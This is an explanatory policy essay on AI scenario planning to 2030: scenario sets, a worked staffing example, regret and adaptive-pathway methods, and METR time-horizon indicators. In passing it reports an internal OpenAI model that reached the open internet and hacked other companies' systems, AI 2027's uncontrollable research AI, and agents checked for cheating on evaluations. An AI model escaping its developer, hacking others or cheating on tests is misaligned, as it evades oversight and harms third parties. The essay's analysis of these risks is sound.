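*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the OECD's scenarios, which address the narrower question of how capable the best AI systems could be in 2030. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper rates nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. Those scores do not change if progress stalls. If it accelerates, seven abilities reach 5 and the two that concern robots reach 4.

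The OECD's main trajectories assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but cannot retain what they learn on the job. The trajectories do not cover employment, so a department that uses them has to work out the effects on jobs itself.

Hobbs and colleagues also express each trajectory as a time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. Their horizon for mid-2030 is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. The 4-hour figure is double what AI could manage at the time of their analysis, which used information up to October 2025. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before in the slowing case, and 10% less time in the accelerating case.

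The lowest figure, 4 hours, was out of date almost immediately. The OECD published the paper in February 2026, and the Government Office for Science cites a METR measurement of 12 hours for that month at the same success rate. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but 4 hours is no longer a usable lower bound.

The figure for continued progress may also be too low. The OECD's arithmetic implies 24-hour days, so going from 12 hours to 24 days takes between five and six doublings. AI would reach 24 days in spring 2029 at the seven-month doubling time the OECD uses, or by about the start of 2028 at a four-month doubling time.

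The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells its scenarios year by year. It builds five scenarios by distinguishing fast from gradual progress, and a world with one dominant AI developer from a world with many. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. Big AI comes closest to fast progress without an explosion. In it, capable AI agents transform productivity but still need human oversight, while a few companies gain control of the market.

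To build these stories, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or does not. One is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The nine factors give 512 combinations. The Centre removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For example, it ruled out combinations in which the AI rivalry between the United States and China escalates without automated AI research, because it thought that governments would not give AI such priority without that automation.

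They also left out a world in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". The fact that a future is missing from the set is therefore no evidence that it is implausible.

| Set | What varies | What stays fixed | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, displacement and international cooperation | No intervention by the British government | None |
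| Hobbs and colleagues | The pace of AI capability | The relative progress of different abilities, except in the variants | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine factors, including automated research, misuse and an international treaty | Different baseline assumptions in each story | None, after the authors considered giving them |

Scenario exercises still include judgements about likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that non-disruptive futures are unlikely. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, although Open Frontier describes the opposite. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but accepted that a much wider range of outcomes was plausible.

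The three sets of scenarios are not independent. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the work of the Centre for Future Generations, and Hobbs also advised on the British set. The OECD interviewed a member of the AI Security Institute, which helped write the British set. All three sets treat both a slowdown and an explosion as plausible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

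### Three exercises

The Government Office for Science recommends three ways of using its scenarios. One is backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the present. For instance, if Britain wants allies to share safety standards for AI by 2030, negotiators may need an agreed text by 2029 and reliable tests by 2028, so research on those tests has to start in 2027. Officials then produce a roadmap that separates the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence.

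Officials stress-test an existing policy by working out, for each scenario, what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. Changes that help in several scenarios deserve priority.

In shock testing, officials assume that something they rely on turns out to be wrong. A policy may fail, as when safety checks agreed with AI companies do not work because nobody can test a general-purpose system in all its uses. A trend may break, so that one company pulls ahead and the others never catch up. Or an unexpected event may upset the plan even though it is good news, such as every country supporting the same safety standards.

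### One hiring plan in five worlds

Imagine a benefits ministry with 10,000 caseworkers at the end of 2026, a tenth of whom leave each year. Its draft plan replaces every leaver with a permanent junior recruit until the end of 2030. The number of caseworkers it will need by then is

staff needed = 10,000 × (claims ÷ claims per worker)

where both quantities are multiples of their 2026 level. The values below are guesses that fit the narratives, not official estimates.

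| Scenario | Claims | Claims per worker | Staff needed | Share of claims that staff could handle without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1.0 | 1.1 | about 9,100 | 91% |
| Open Frontier | 1.2 | 1.5 | 8,000 | 67% |
| Augmented Growth | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Transformation Economy | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 25% |
| Take-Off | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3,000 | 17% |

In Slow Burn, the plan nearly works. Public opposition and legal liability limit what AI may do by itself, so the ministry still needs most of its staff. But AI takes over much of the routine processing the recruits trained for, so the ministry has to teach them to supervise and check the AI's work.

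In the Open Frontier scenario, the ministry ends up with 2,000 more caseworkers than it needs and no extra security specialists as cyberattacks multiply. Security specialists may not be hard to recruit, since technology firms are laying people off. Cheap open-weight models also let the ministry run AI on its own computers, which makes it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

The staffing problem is different under Augmented Growth because pay rises quickly for private-sector workers who use AI well. The ministry may lose its best people while half its posts are unnecessary, and those who stay may forget how to decide claims without AI.

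In Transformation Economy, claims rise while tax revenue falls. The ministry employs 6,000 more caseworkers than it needs, and any it dismisses may become claimants. If it had stopped hiring juniors years earlier, it would have a smaller surplus but few experienced staff in the 2030s.

Take-Off exposes a flaw in the formula, which assigns the fewest staff where AI is least trustworthy. Caseworkers approve recommendations they hardly understand. If the ministry had to switch the system off, 3,000 people could process only about a sixth of the claims. The ministry therefore needs a minimum number of people who can pay urgent claims by hand, whatever staffing level the formula gives.

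A four-year hiring freeze would leave about 6,600 caseworkers, too few for Slow Burn and Open Frontier but too many for the other three scenarios. The ministry could do better by filling vacancies in 2027 and 2028 with fixed-term contracts and deciding later whether to renew them, because progress slows only after 2028 in the two slower scenarios and large-scale automation arrives only from 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In every scenario, it would also benefit from training staff to supervise AI and keeping a team that can work without it.

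Stress testing shows that the length of the contracts matters as much as the number of recruits, but it doesn't show how large the manual team should be or how much to pay for flexibility. Planners compare such options using regret tables, which show how far each option falls short of the best choice in each scenario, and adaptive pathways, which are sequences of measures with planned points for changing course.

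The Government Office for Science also describes how the Department of Health and Social Care used the scenarios. The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further ahead and discussed them with clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use and govern it. This makes the exercise more relevant to the department but a less demanding test of its plans. For example, a hospital computing programme that is worthwhile only if AI keeps improving could succeed in all three scenarios and still fail in Slow Burn.

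### A single storyline

The AI Futures Project instead describes one future in much greater detail. *AI 2027* is a forecast in story form. In its version of 2027, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI system to make its research 50 times faster without knowing whether it can trust the system, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A second storyline, *Plan A*, recommends how the United States government should act as AI becomes transformative.

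The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes the case for this method, arguing that anyone who proposes a policy should be able to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer works out what happens next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interest. Failure to write a convincing story is a serious warning about the policy, though writing one does not prove that the policy is good.

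Some proposals turn out to be little more than appealing words. A call for "democratic" AI development, for instance, may not specify who would decide what. Others are incomplete. Many strategists want the United States to reach AGI before China, but few explain what it would do with a one-year lead. A proposal may also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must either use a system it may not be able to control or fall behind its rival. A law that makes developers liable for damage would hardly affect that choice, though it could still help against other dangers, such as malicious use.

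Writing a detailed story can also reveal missing steps. The AI Futures Project wanted its recommended storyline to include an agreement between the United States and China to pause development. While writing it, the team realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

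The hiring plan would benefit from the same treatment. Suppose the ministry decides in early 2029 not to renew its fixed-term contracts. Buying an AI system takes a year, and a court then rules that a person must decide every appeal. Claims rise while the backlog grows and the temporary staff leave. The table of staffing needs does not show this problem because it describes only the end of 2030.

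But the result of the test depends heavily on the story. The AI Futures Project calls retraining a bad response to AGI, because AI could soon do the new jobs as well. That makes sense if AI automates all office work and then most manual work. In the Augmented Growth scenario, where many new jobs appear, retraining could be valuable. Planners can therefore use a single storyline to see how a plan would unfold, but they need a set of scenarios to find out where it would work.

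Detail also makes a story more persuasive and less probable. If a story has ten uncertain turns and each has an 80% chance of following from the previous ones, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers may still find it more believable than a bare outline, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project admits this danger and thinks getting too attached to one storyline is perhaps the greatest risk of its method. Its remedies are to write several storylines and favour policies that would also work in other plausible worlds.

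### Likelihood, adoption and missing policies

The lack of probabilities becomes a problem when a department has to decide what to fund. Suppose a programme costs £10 million and saves £30 million, but only in Transformation Economy. If officials give all five scenarios equal weight, they are in effect assuming that each has a 20% chance. The expected saving is then £6 million, so they reject the programme. If they think Transformation Economy has a 40% chance, the expected saving is £12 million and they approve it.

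The Government Office for Science replies that nobody can resolve this kind of uncertainty by collecting data or calculating odds. Another obstacle is technical: the scenarios' probabilities need not add up to 100%, because the future may combine several scenarios or move from one to another. Officials could more sensibly give probability ranges for the three capability paths in the British set, where progress slows, continues or takes off, because these are closer to being mutually exclusive. Leaving out probabilities is reasonable in a document for the whole of government, but a department choosing between two programmes will have to weigh the scenarios somehow, and it should do so openly.

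The assumed link between capability and adoption is a more serious weakness. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will spread more widely, and that law, distrust or the cost of computing power could prevent this. In the British set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The set has no scenario in which AI could do most office work but few organisations use it. In that case, criminals might still exploit the technology while the productivity gains failed to appear, and the benefits ministry would need almost all of its recruits and more security staff. Departments should add this scenario to the official five, especially if their own rules or computer systems slow adoption.

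All five British scenarios also leave out any intervention by the British government, because officials could not test a new policy in a world that already contained it. Other governments do act. In Augmented Growth, for example, dangerous incidents prompt allied countries to agree safety standards. Leaving out British policy produces a strange picture in which unemployment reaches recession levels and ministers do nothing. The Government Office for Science itself called such inaction implausible in its first edition. The omission also means that each department tests its plans against a world that other departments' plans might change considerably.

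The Centre for Future Generations includes government action in its stories. In one ending of Plateau, criminals use modified open-weight models for a wave of cyberattacks, and the United States, the EU and China then ban the publication of very large models. Readers can see how events might lead to a policy and what might follow from it, but an official who wanted to test such a ban would first have to remove it from the story. A department could combine the two approaches by running its test twice, once without any new policies and once with the measures that other departments are likely to adopt.

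### Whether scenarios change decisions

According to the Government Office for Science, departments have widely used the first edition of its scenarios to test policies, and there is still regular demand for it. This doesn't show that the scenarios influenced policy, because a department can hold a workshop and then carry on with its original plan. The health department's case study describes how officials adapted the scenarios and checked them with experts, but doesn't name any policy that they changed as a result.

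The clearest documented changes are in the views of people who wrote scenarios. The AI Futures Project reports that finding a gap in its storyline changed its policy priorities. Scenario writers at the Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Outside experts persuaded them that a long standoff was also possible, so they added a second ending. Both organisations were reporting on their own work, and neither had to commit public money. Still, these cases suggest that officials may learn more from adapting a scenario to their own field than from reading a finished one.

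A government could test with little effort whether scenarios change its plans. Before an exercise, the benefits ministry could write down its hiring plan and the reasons for it. One team would then review the plan with the scenarios and another without them. If only the team with the scenarios proposed fixed-term contracts, that would be some evidence that the scenarios had made a difference. The ministry would need to repeat the comparison with other plans to rule out chance, and only later events could show whether the new contracts were a good idea.

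## Choosing policies that work across scenarios

A department that has tested several plans against different scenarios still has to choose a plan. If its officials agreed on how likely each scenario was, they could work out which plan would do best on average. When they disagree, they can compare how badly each plan might turn out, or look for a plan they can change later.

### Expected cost and regret

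Suppose a government is preparing for AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks. It can wait, build reserve capacity (trained staff and contracts that it can expand quickly) or take full action now. The costs below are invented and include spending and damage.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Very fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Build reserve capacity | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Full action now | 40 | 30 | 40 |

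Officials calculate an option's expected cost by multiplying its cost in each world by that world's probability and adding the results. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, waiting has an expected cost of 38, reserve capacity 23 and full action 37. Waiting costs 10 less than reserve capacity in the slow world and 40 more in either of the others. If s is the probability of slow progress, waiting is therefore better than reserve capacity only if 10s > 40(1 − s), or s > 80%.

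Planners can use regret to choose a policy without assigning probabilities to futures. The climate-policy paper *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) defines regret as the difference between a policy's performance in a given future and that of the best policy for that future. In the example, the lowest possible costs are 0, 20 and 40, and subtracting each one from the costs in its column gives the regrets.

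| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Build reserve capacity | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Full action now | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Under the minimax regret rule, officials choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is reserve capacity. Under a more pessimistic rule, they would compare only the worst cost of each option and choose full action, whose cost never exceeds 40. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes that kind of rule as often too conservative.

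Minimax regret still depends on the cost estimates. Suppose the reserve costs 50 in the slow world, perhaps because its staff sit idle while full action would at least have modernised the government's computers. The reserve's largest regret then rises to 50, so full action, with a largest regret of 40, becomes the better choice. The choice changes once the reserve's slow-world cost passes 40, so officials would do well to check that estimate before arguing about the pace of AI.

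The result also depends on which options are listed, a well-known weakness of the rule. For example, we can return to the original costs and add an extreme measure that costs 100, 80 and 0 in the three worlds. Nobody would choose it, because its regret in the slow world is 100. But it lowers the best possible cost in the very fast world to 0, which raises the largest regret of reserve capacity to 60. Full action then becomes the best option under the rule, even though its costs and those of reserve capacity are unchanged.

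Disagreements about how likely a scenario is can also become disagreements about whether to include it. A department that leaves out very fast progress gives it no weight, while one that adds a remote catastrophe may find that this scenario alone determines its choice of policy. Minimax regret is therefore a useful second check, but officials still have to judge which scenarios are plausible.

They can also combine the two approaches. The climate-policy paper used expected values for uncertain quantities within each of 100 models and compared policies by their largest regret across the models. Someone planning for AI could similarly assign probabilities to the price of computing power but use separate scenarios for whether automated research will speed up progress.

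### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making extends this kind of comparison to many more futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy. They define a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios, judged by the values of the different parties to the decision. The parties may disagree about which outcomes are good as well as about what will happen. A finance ministry and a trade union could accept the same forecast of job losses and still rank the policies differently.

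Analysts list the measures a government could take, the uncertainties outside its control, the standards for judging results and the possible relationships between them. A computer then calculates the results for hundreds to millions of combinations. The analysts look for conditions in which a promising strategy does badly, revise the strategy and test it again. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing is meant to improve decisions, not predictions.

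Officials can apply the same reasoning to the small example by asking which probabilities would change the decision, rather than trying to get everyone to agree on them. Reserve capacity has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of slow progress is below 80% and the chance of very fast progress is below a third. An official who puts very fast progress at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 30% can therefore support the same plan, as long as both put slow progress below 80%.

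Lempert and his co-authors applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed near-term strategy was robust. The most promising strategy, which they called Safety Valve, set an environmental milestone but let society relax it if the cost became too high. It still did poorly in some futures, which the researchers examined separately so that decision-makers would know what risk remained.

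Governments and firms planning for AI lack a well-tested model of how AI capability affects jobs, crime or growth. Running a poor model a million times would make a plan look much better tested than it is. For most departments, a dozen cases that officials can discuss and criticise are probably a better start.

According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), planners who skip such tests may get stuck because they can't agree on assumptions, or may adopt a confident plan that fails when events differ from what they expected. The paper finds that frontier developers' safety policies are strong on whether one company should release a model, but weak on how several companies and governments would respond together in a crisis. A company could follow its own policy perfectly and still be unprepared for an accident at a competitor.

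### Plans that can change course

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from an existing plan. Planners list its assumptions and identify the critical ones that events could overturn. They then choose signposts, or signs that an assumption is failing. They can also take shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

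The benefits ministry with 10,000 caseworkers might assume that the law will still require a person to decide every appeal. A court case about automated decisions would be a signpost. The ministry could shape events by explaining to parliament why human decisions matter, and hedge by hiring some appeal staff on fixed-term contracts. The method needs no computer model and works well for a small department, but it depends on a good list of assumptions, and planners easily overlook the ones that everybody shares.

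Planners who use adaptive pathways also consider the order in which measures are used. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed the method for Dutch water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. For each measure, planners identify a tipping point, the conditions under which the measure no longer meets its objective. They then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions will arrive, which gives the measure an uncertain "sell-by date", after which another measure has to replace it.

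The resulting map resembles that of a metro, with measures as lines and opportunities to switch between them as stations. In an example from the paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four replacements work for a century in every scenario, a third fails in one scenario, and the fourth lasts only about another five years. A scorecard of costs and side effects helps decision-makers compare the routes, since the cheapest first step may lead to an expensive second one or rule out better options.

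The Environment Agency used this method to plan London's flood defences. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s, but rising seas will eventually exceed what it can handle. For the agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, planners worked out how much sea-level rise each option could cope with, from higher walls and an improved barrier to a new barrier downstream. They then arranged the options into routes, which let them plan without choosing a single forecast of sea level. Haasnoot and colleagues note that the project used decision trees to analyse the sequence of decisions.

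The agency monitors the sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and reviews the plan regularly. Its 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising defences upriver of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also called for a decision by 2040 on how to upgrade or replace the barrier, so that the new defences could be ready by 2070. The thirty years between those dates allow for design, approval and construction, which take so long that delaying the decision is dangerous even though the barrier still works well.

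AI policies can also stop working as AI improves. Suppose a safety rule requires people to review complete pieces of AI work, and that it fails once AI's time horizon, the length of project it can complete half the time, reaches 160 hours. METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 160 would take about 3.7 doublings. The rule would fail around April 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, around May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

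If a replacement takes 18 months to prepare, officials should start in October 2026 even at the slowest of these rates. At the faster rates, they should have started in 2025. The Thames planners could monitor sea levels for a decade before committing to a new barrier, but AI regulators may have to start work on the next rule as soon as they adopt the current one.

There is little evidence that these methods lead to better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues tested theirs only on paper, by applying it to the Rhine delta, and they cite Dewar's warning that nobody can prove a planning method's worth in the short term. Proof would require a competing plan run in parallel. The Thames plan does show that a government agency can maintain such a plan for more than ten years and change a major deadline because of it.

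### Which AI policies depend on the timeline

Sarma and colleagues divide AI policies into those that make sense whenever transformative AI arrives and those that make sense only on particular timelines. For governments, the first group includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. These policies build institutions and don't depend on a specific technical design, so they would remain useful if something quite different replaced today's AI models. Aggressive near-term safety requirements assume short timelines, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes longer ones. Officials who choose a policy that depends on timelines should state the assumption and plan to revisit it.

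The right timing also varies by policy area. Research funding and training should continue steadily, because research programmes and skilled workforces take years to build and interruptions are wasteful. Security measures should follow what AI can do, and labour-market support should follow its visible effects on jobs and wages.

Governments must prepare the administration for labour-market support years before it is needed. Many policies, like this one, have a cheap part that officials can prepare now and an expensive part they can decide on later.

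The advice on steady investment is less convincing for computing infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should support it whatever the timeline, because construction takes so long. But a government that builds a very large data centre is betting that demand will arrive before the chips become obsolete. Training engineers is a safer investment, because they can move to other work if demand is late.

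### Five criteria for low-regret action

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has turned the idea into a list for the US government. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, recommend 23 measures to prepare for AI that does more and more AI research itself. They require every measure to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
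- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

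The third criterion comes closest to limiting regret if AI progress is slow. The others protect against different mistakes, such as a safety rule that lets the least careful developer pull ahead. The companion essay *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says its writers chose such strict conditions because they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing (deliberately slowing AI development) would outweigh its disadvantages, and because they worry that governments would regulate badly.

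Fist and his co-authors believe that all 23 measures pass. Some do so more easily than others.

| Recommendation | Value if AI progress is slow | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government can still test models for present dangers | The centre may become too close to the companies |
| More investment in cyber and biological defences | It helps against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics | The criteria set no limit on spending |
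| Technology to verify how others use AI chips | Companies could prove that they kept certain data out of training | Governments may never make an agreement that needs it |
| Stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | It may preserve an American lead | The controls also affect harmless uses |
| More electricity capacity | Other customers can use the power | It is expensive if demand disappoints |

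There is a strong case for funding CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Its budget would be small by federal standards, and its staff could advise the agencies responsible for health, cybersecurity and finance. But the Institute for Progress also wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier developers and sign contracts with those companies, which might include subsidised computing power for safety teams. Officials who work beside a company every day may learn a lot but become reluctant to criticise it. Separating the staff who work with developers from those who judge their models would reduce this risk.

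Developing verification technology is cheap, though it may never be needed. If two rival countries later wanted to limit dangerous AI research, each would need a way to check on the other. One idea is to measure a data centre's power use to tell whether it is training a model or running one. Another is to repeat a small sample of its calculations and compare the results. Fist and colleagues report that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification. They put the cost of an ideal cluster of chips for testing prototypes at tens of millions of dollars. If the two countries never wanted a limit, the financial loss would be modest.

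Export controls fit the criteria poorly. The same chip can run a hospital's software or a dangerous experiment, so the controls do not target only harmful development, and they slow the spread of AI in countries that cannot buy the chips. The institute instead defends them by arguing that an American lead would allow more time to manage risks and give Washington more influence in negotiations. That may be a good reason, but the drawbacks remain if AI progress proves slow. Whether a measure counts as low-regret also depends on whom it harms, so a foreign government would fill in the regret table differently.

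### AI as a normal technology

Some disagreements about these policies come from differing views of what kind of technology AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

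Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their adoption and their diffusion through the economy. Methods may improve very quickly while the later stages remain slow. Firms have to reorganise their work, as factories did for electricity. Professions have to change their standards, and organisations move cautiously where a mistake could kill someone. They therefore expect society to have time to learn from experience, and more human jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising the results.

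Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models refuse dangerous requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user is a salesperson or a fraudster, but email filters, bank checks and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. The two researchers therefore favor helping institutions withstand and recover from harm (resilience) over restricting access to powerful models (non-proliferation). Restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society badly exposed if a restricted model leaked.

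The resilience measures they favour include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and stronger cyber defences. They also support competition and open models, though they acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one appeared. But drastic measures designed for superintelligence would needlessly increase inequality and concentrate power if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

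Slow diffusion gives less protection against harm that begins inside AI companies. Fist and colleagues describe how a model that OpenAI was using internally got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. This did not require any outside firm to adopt the model. The case for resilience is also stronger in some fields than in others. Defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, as Fist and colleagues point out, but protecting against engineered diseases in advance looks much harder. Governments may reasonably leave general-purpose models open and still restrict access to the few capabilities that have no good defence against them.

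Narayanan and Kapoor later looked for common ground with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years. Their joint statement appeared in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning roughly AI that can match people across cognitive work. They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that most existing tests of AI would soon become too easy, and that nobody yet knew how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

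Both groups therefore supported transparency, audits and incident reporting, and wanted governments to build the capacity to understand what AI companies are doing. They generally welcomed the spread of AI through the economy but opposed giving today's systems control over critical decisions. They also thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

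The two sides differ on whether strong AGI is likely to arrive soon and whether people could control what follows. Their answers determine how they view measures with large downsides. The *AI 2027* team's recommended storyline includes an agreement between the United States and China to pause development, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor warn against building policy around such restrictions. But both sides support transparency and government expertise. Because they expect very different futures, this is good evidence that those measures are worth taking in either future. It is weaker evidence that the measures would be sufficient.

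### The expensive measures that low-regret lists leave out

Critics can object that a list of low-regret measures excludes, by design, any measure that is useful only in the dangerous case. A country could follow the whole list, have excellent evaluators and well-written guidelines, and still be unable to stop an attack. In the invented example, reserve capacity still costs 20 more than full action if progress is very fast.

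Planners can prepare an expensive measure without yet carrying it out. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the capacity and resources for early action that they can scale up. The Institute for Progress similarly does not want the government to commit now to its proposed guidelines for very rapid AI progress, but thinks that planning for the "day after" would be valuable in itself. It also calls CAISI's $84 million a minimum and expects a real response to automated AI research to need substantially more.

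Whether preparation is enough depends on how quickly the government can finish the work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an emergency defence costs 30 and prevents 100 of damage, but only if progress is very fast. Buying it now is better than doing nothing if the probability of very fast progress is above 30%. The government could instead spend 3 now on designs, permits and contracts, and the other 27 only when it sees very fast progress coming.

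If the defence would always be ready in time, the two-step plan is better than doing nothing when the probability of very fast progress is above about 4%, and it is never worse than buying everything now. If the defence would be ready only half the time, that threshold rises to 13%, and buying everything now becomes the best choice above about 35%. If it would be ready less than 30% of the time, the two-step plan loses money even when very fast progress is certain.

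The objection therefore holds for measures that take a long time to complete. Possible examples are vaccine factories and buildings secure enough to protect AI models from foreign spies, which cannot be built in a month under any contract. A government that thinks very fast progress is reasonably likely should start on some of these now and accept that it may regret the expense. It should publish how likely such progress must be for the spending to be worthwhile, so that critics can challenge the figure.

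The objection is weaker for measures that a government can carry out quickly but finds hard to undo, such as a sweeping ban on open models. Preparing the legal powers costs little, but using them too early could do lasting damage. Xavier suggests that public bodies classify each use of AI partly by how easily they could reverse an error, and they could judge their own policies in the same way. The two-step plan also assumes that officials can recognise very fast progress when it begins and distinguish it from a temporary surge. If they respond to a false alarm, the government would spend the remaining 27 for nothing. The defence could be left half-built if they recognise fast progress too late.

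## How to monitor the pace of AI progress

A plan that postpones its expensive steps works only if officials notice in time that AI progress has sped up. They therefore need indicators, which are quantities they track to tell which scenario is unfolding.

A useful indicator changes early enough for planners to respond. A benefits ministry that waits for claims to rise has no time left to buy and test new software, whereas a jump in AI's success rate on sample claims might give it a year's notice. The indicator should also be hard to game. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. Finally, the indicator has to be measured often, since yearly readings are three doublings apart if AI's doubling time is four months.

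An indicator of AI progress should give different readings in the scenarios under consideration. If officials think fast and slow progress are equally likely, a reading that would occur 80% of the time under fast progress and 20% under slow progress should raise their probability of fast progress to 80%. If the figures are 90% and 80%, the reading should raise it only to 53%. High AI investment is often a weak signal because investors spend heavily before busts as well as booms.

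Indicators near the start of the chain from AI investment to social change, such as spending on chips, give the most warning. Later indicators, such as productivity, are better evidence that society is changing.

### Computing power and investment

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals. They give a medium rating to scaling laws, the statistical relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They give a low rating to forecasts of particular dates and of economic effects. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict when AGI will arrive.

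Computing power is a useful indicator for planners because companies commit to chips and data centres long before they train models on them. A halt in construction would be early evidence of a slowdown. But AI progress requires more than computing power, and investors can all make the same mistake.

Progress can also speed up without a matching change in computing power. When Anthropic's models began to improve faster in 2026, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. An official who tracked only training compute would have missed the speedup.

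### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is the best-known measure of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation derives it from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times.
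2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check whether it cheated or ran out of its computing allowance.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

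The curve is an average, and results vary widely around it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and an experienced employee might need much less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

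When METR added the Mythos preview to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added far longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

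### Why the doubling time runs from 89 days to seven months

Analysts calculate the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so the result depends on which models they include. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* later gave separate doubling times for more recent periods.

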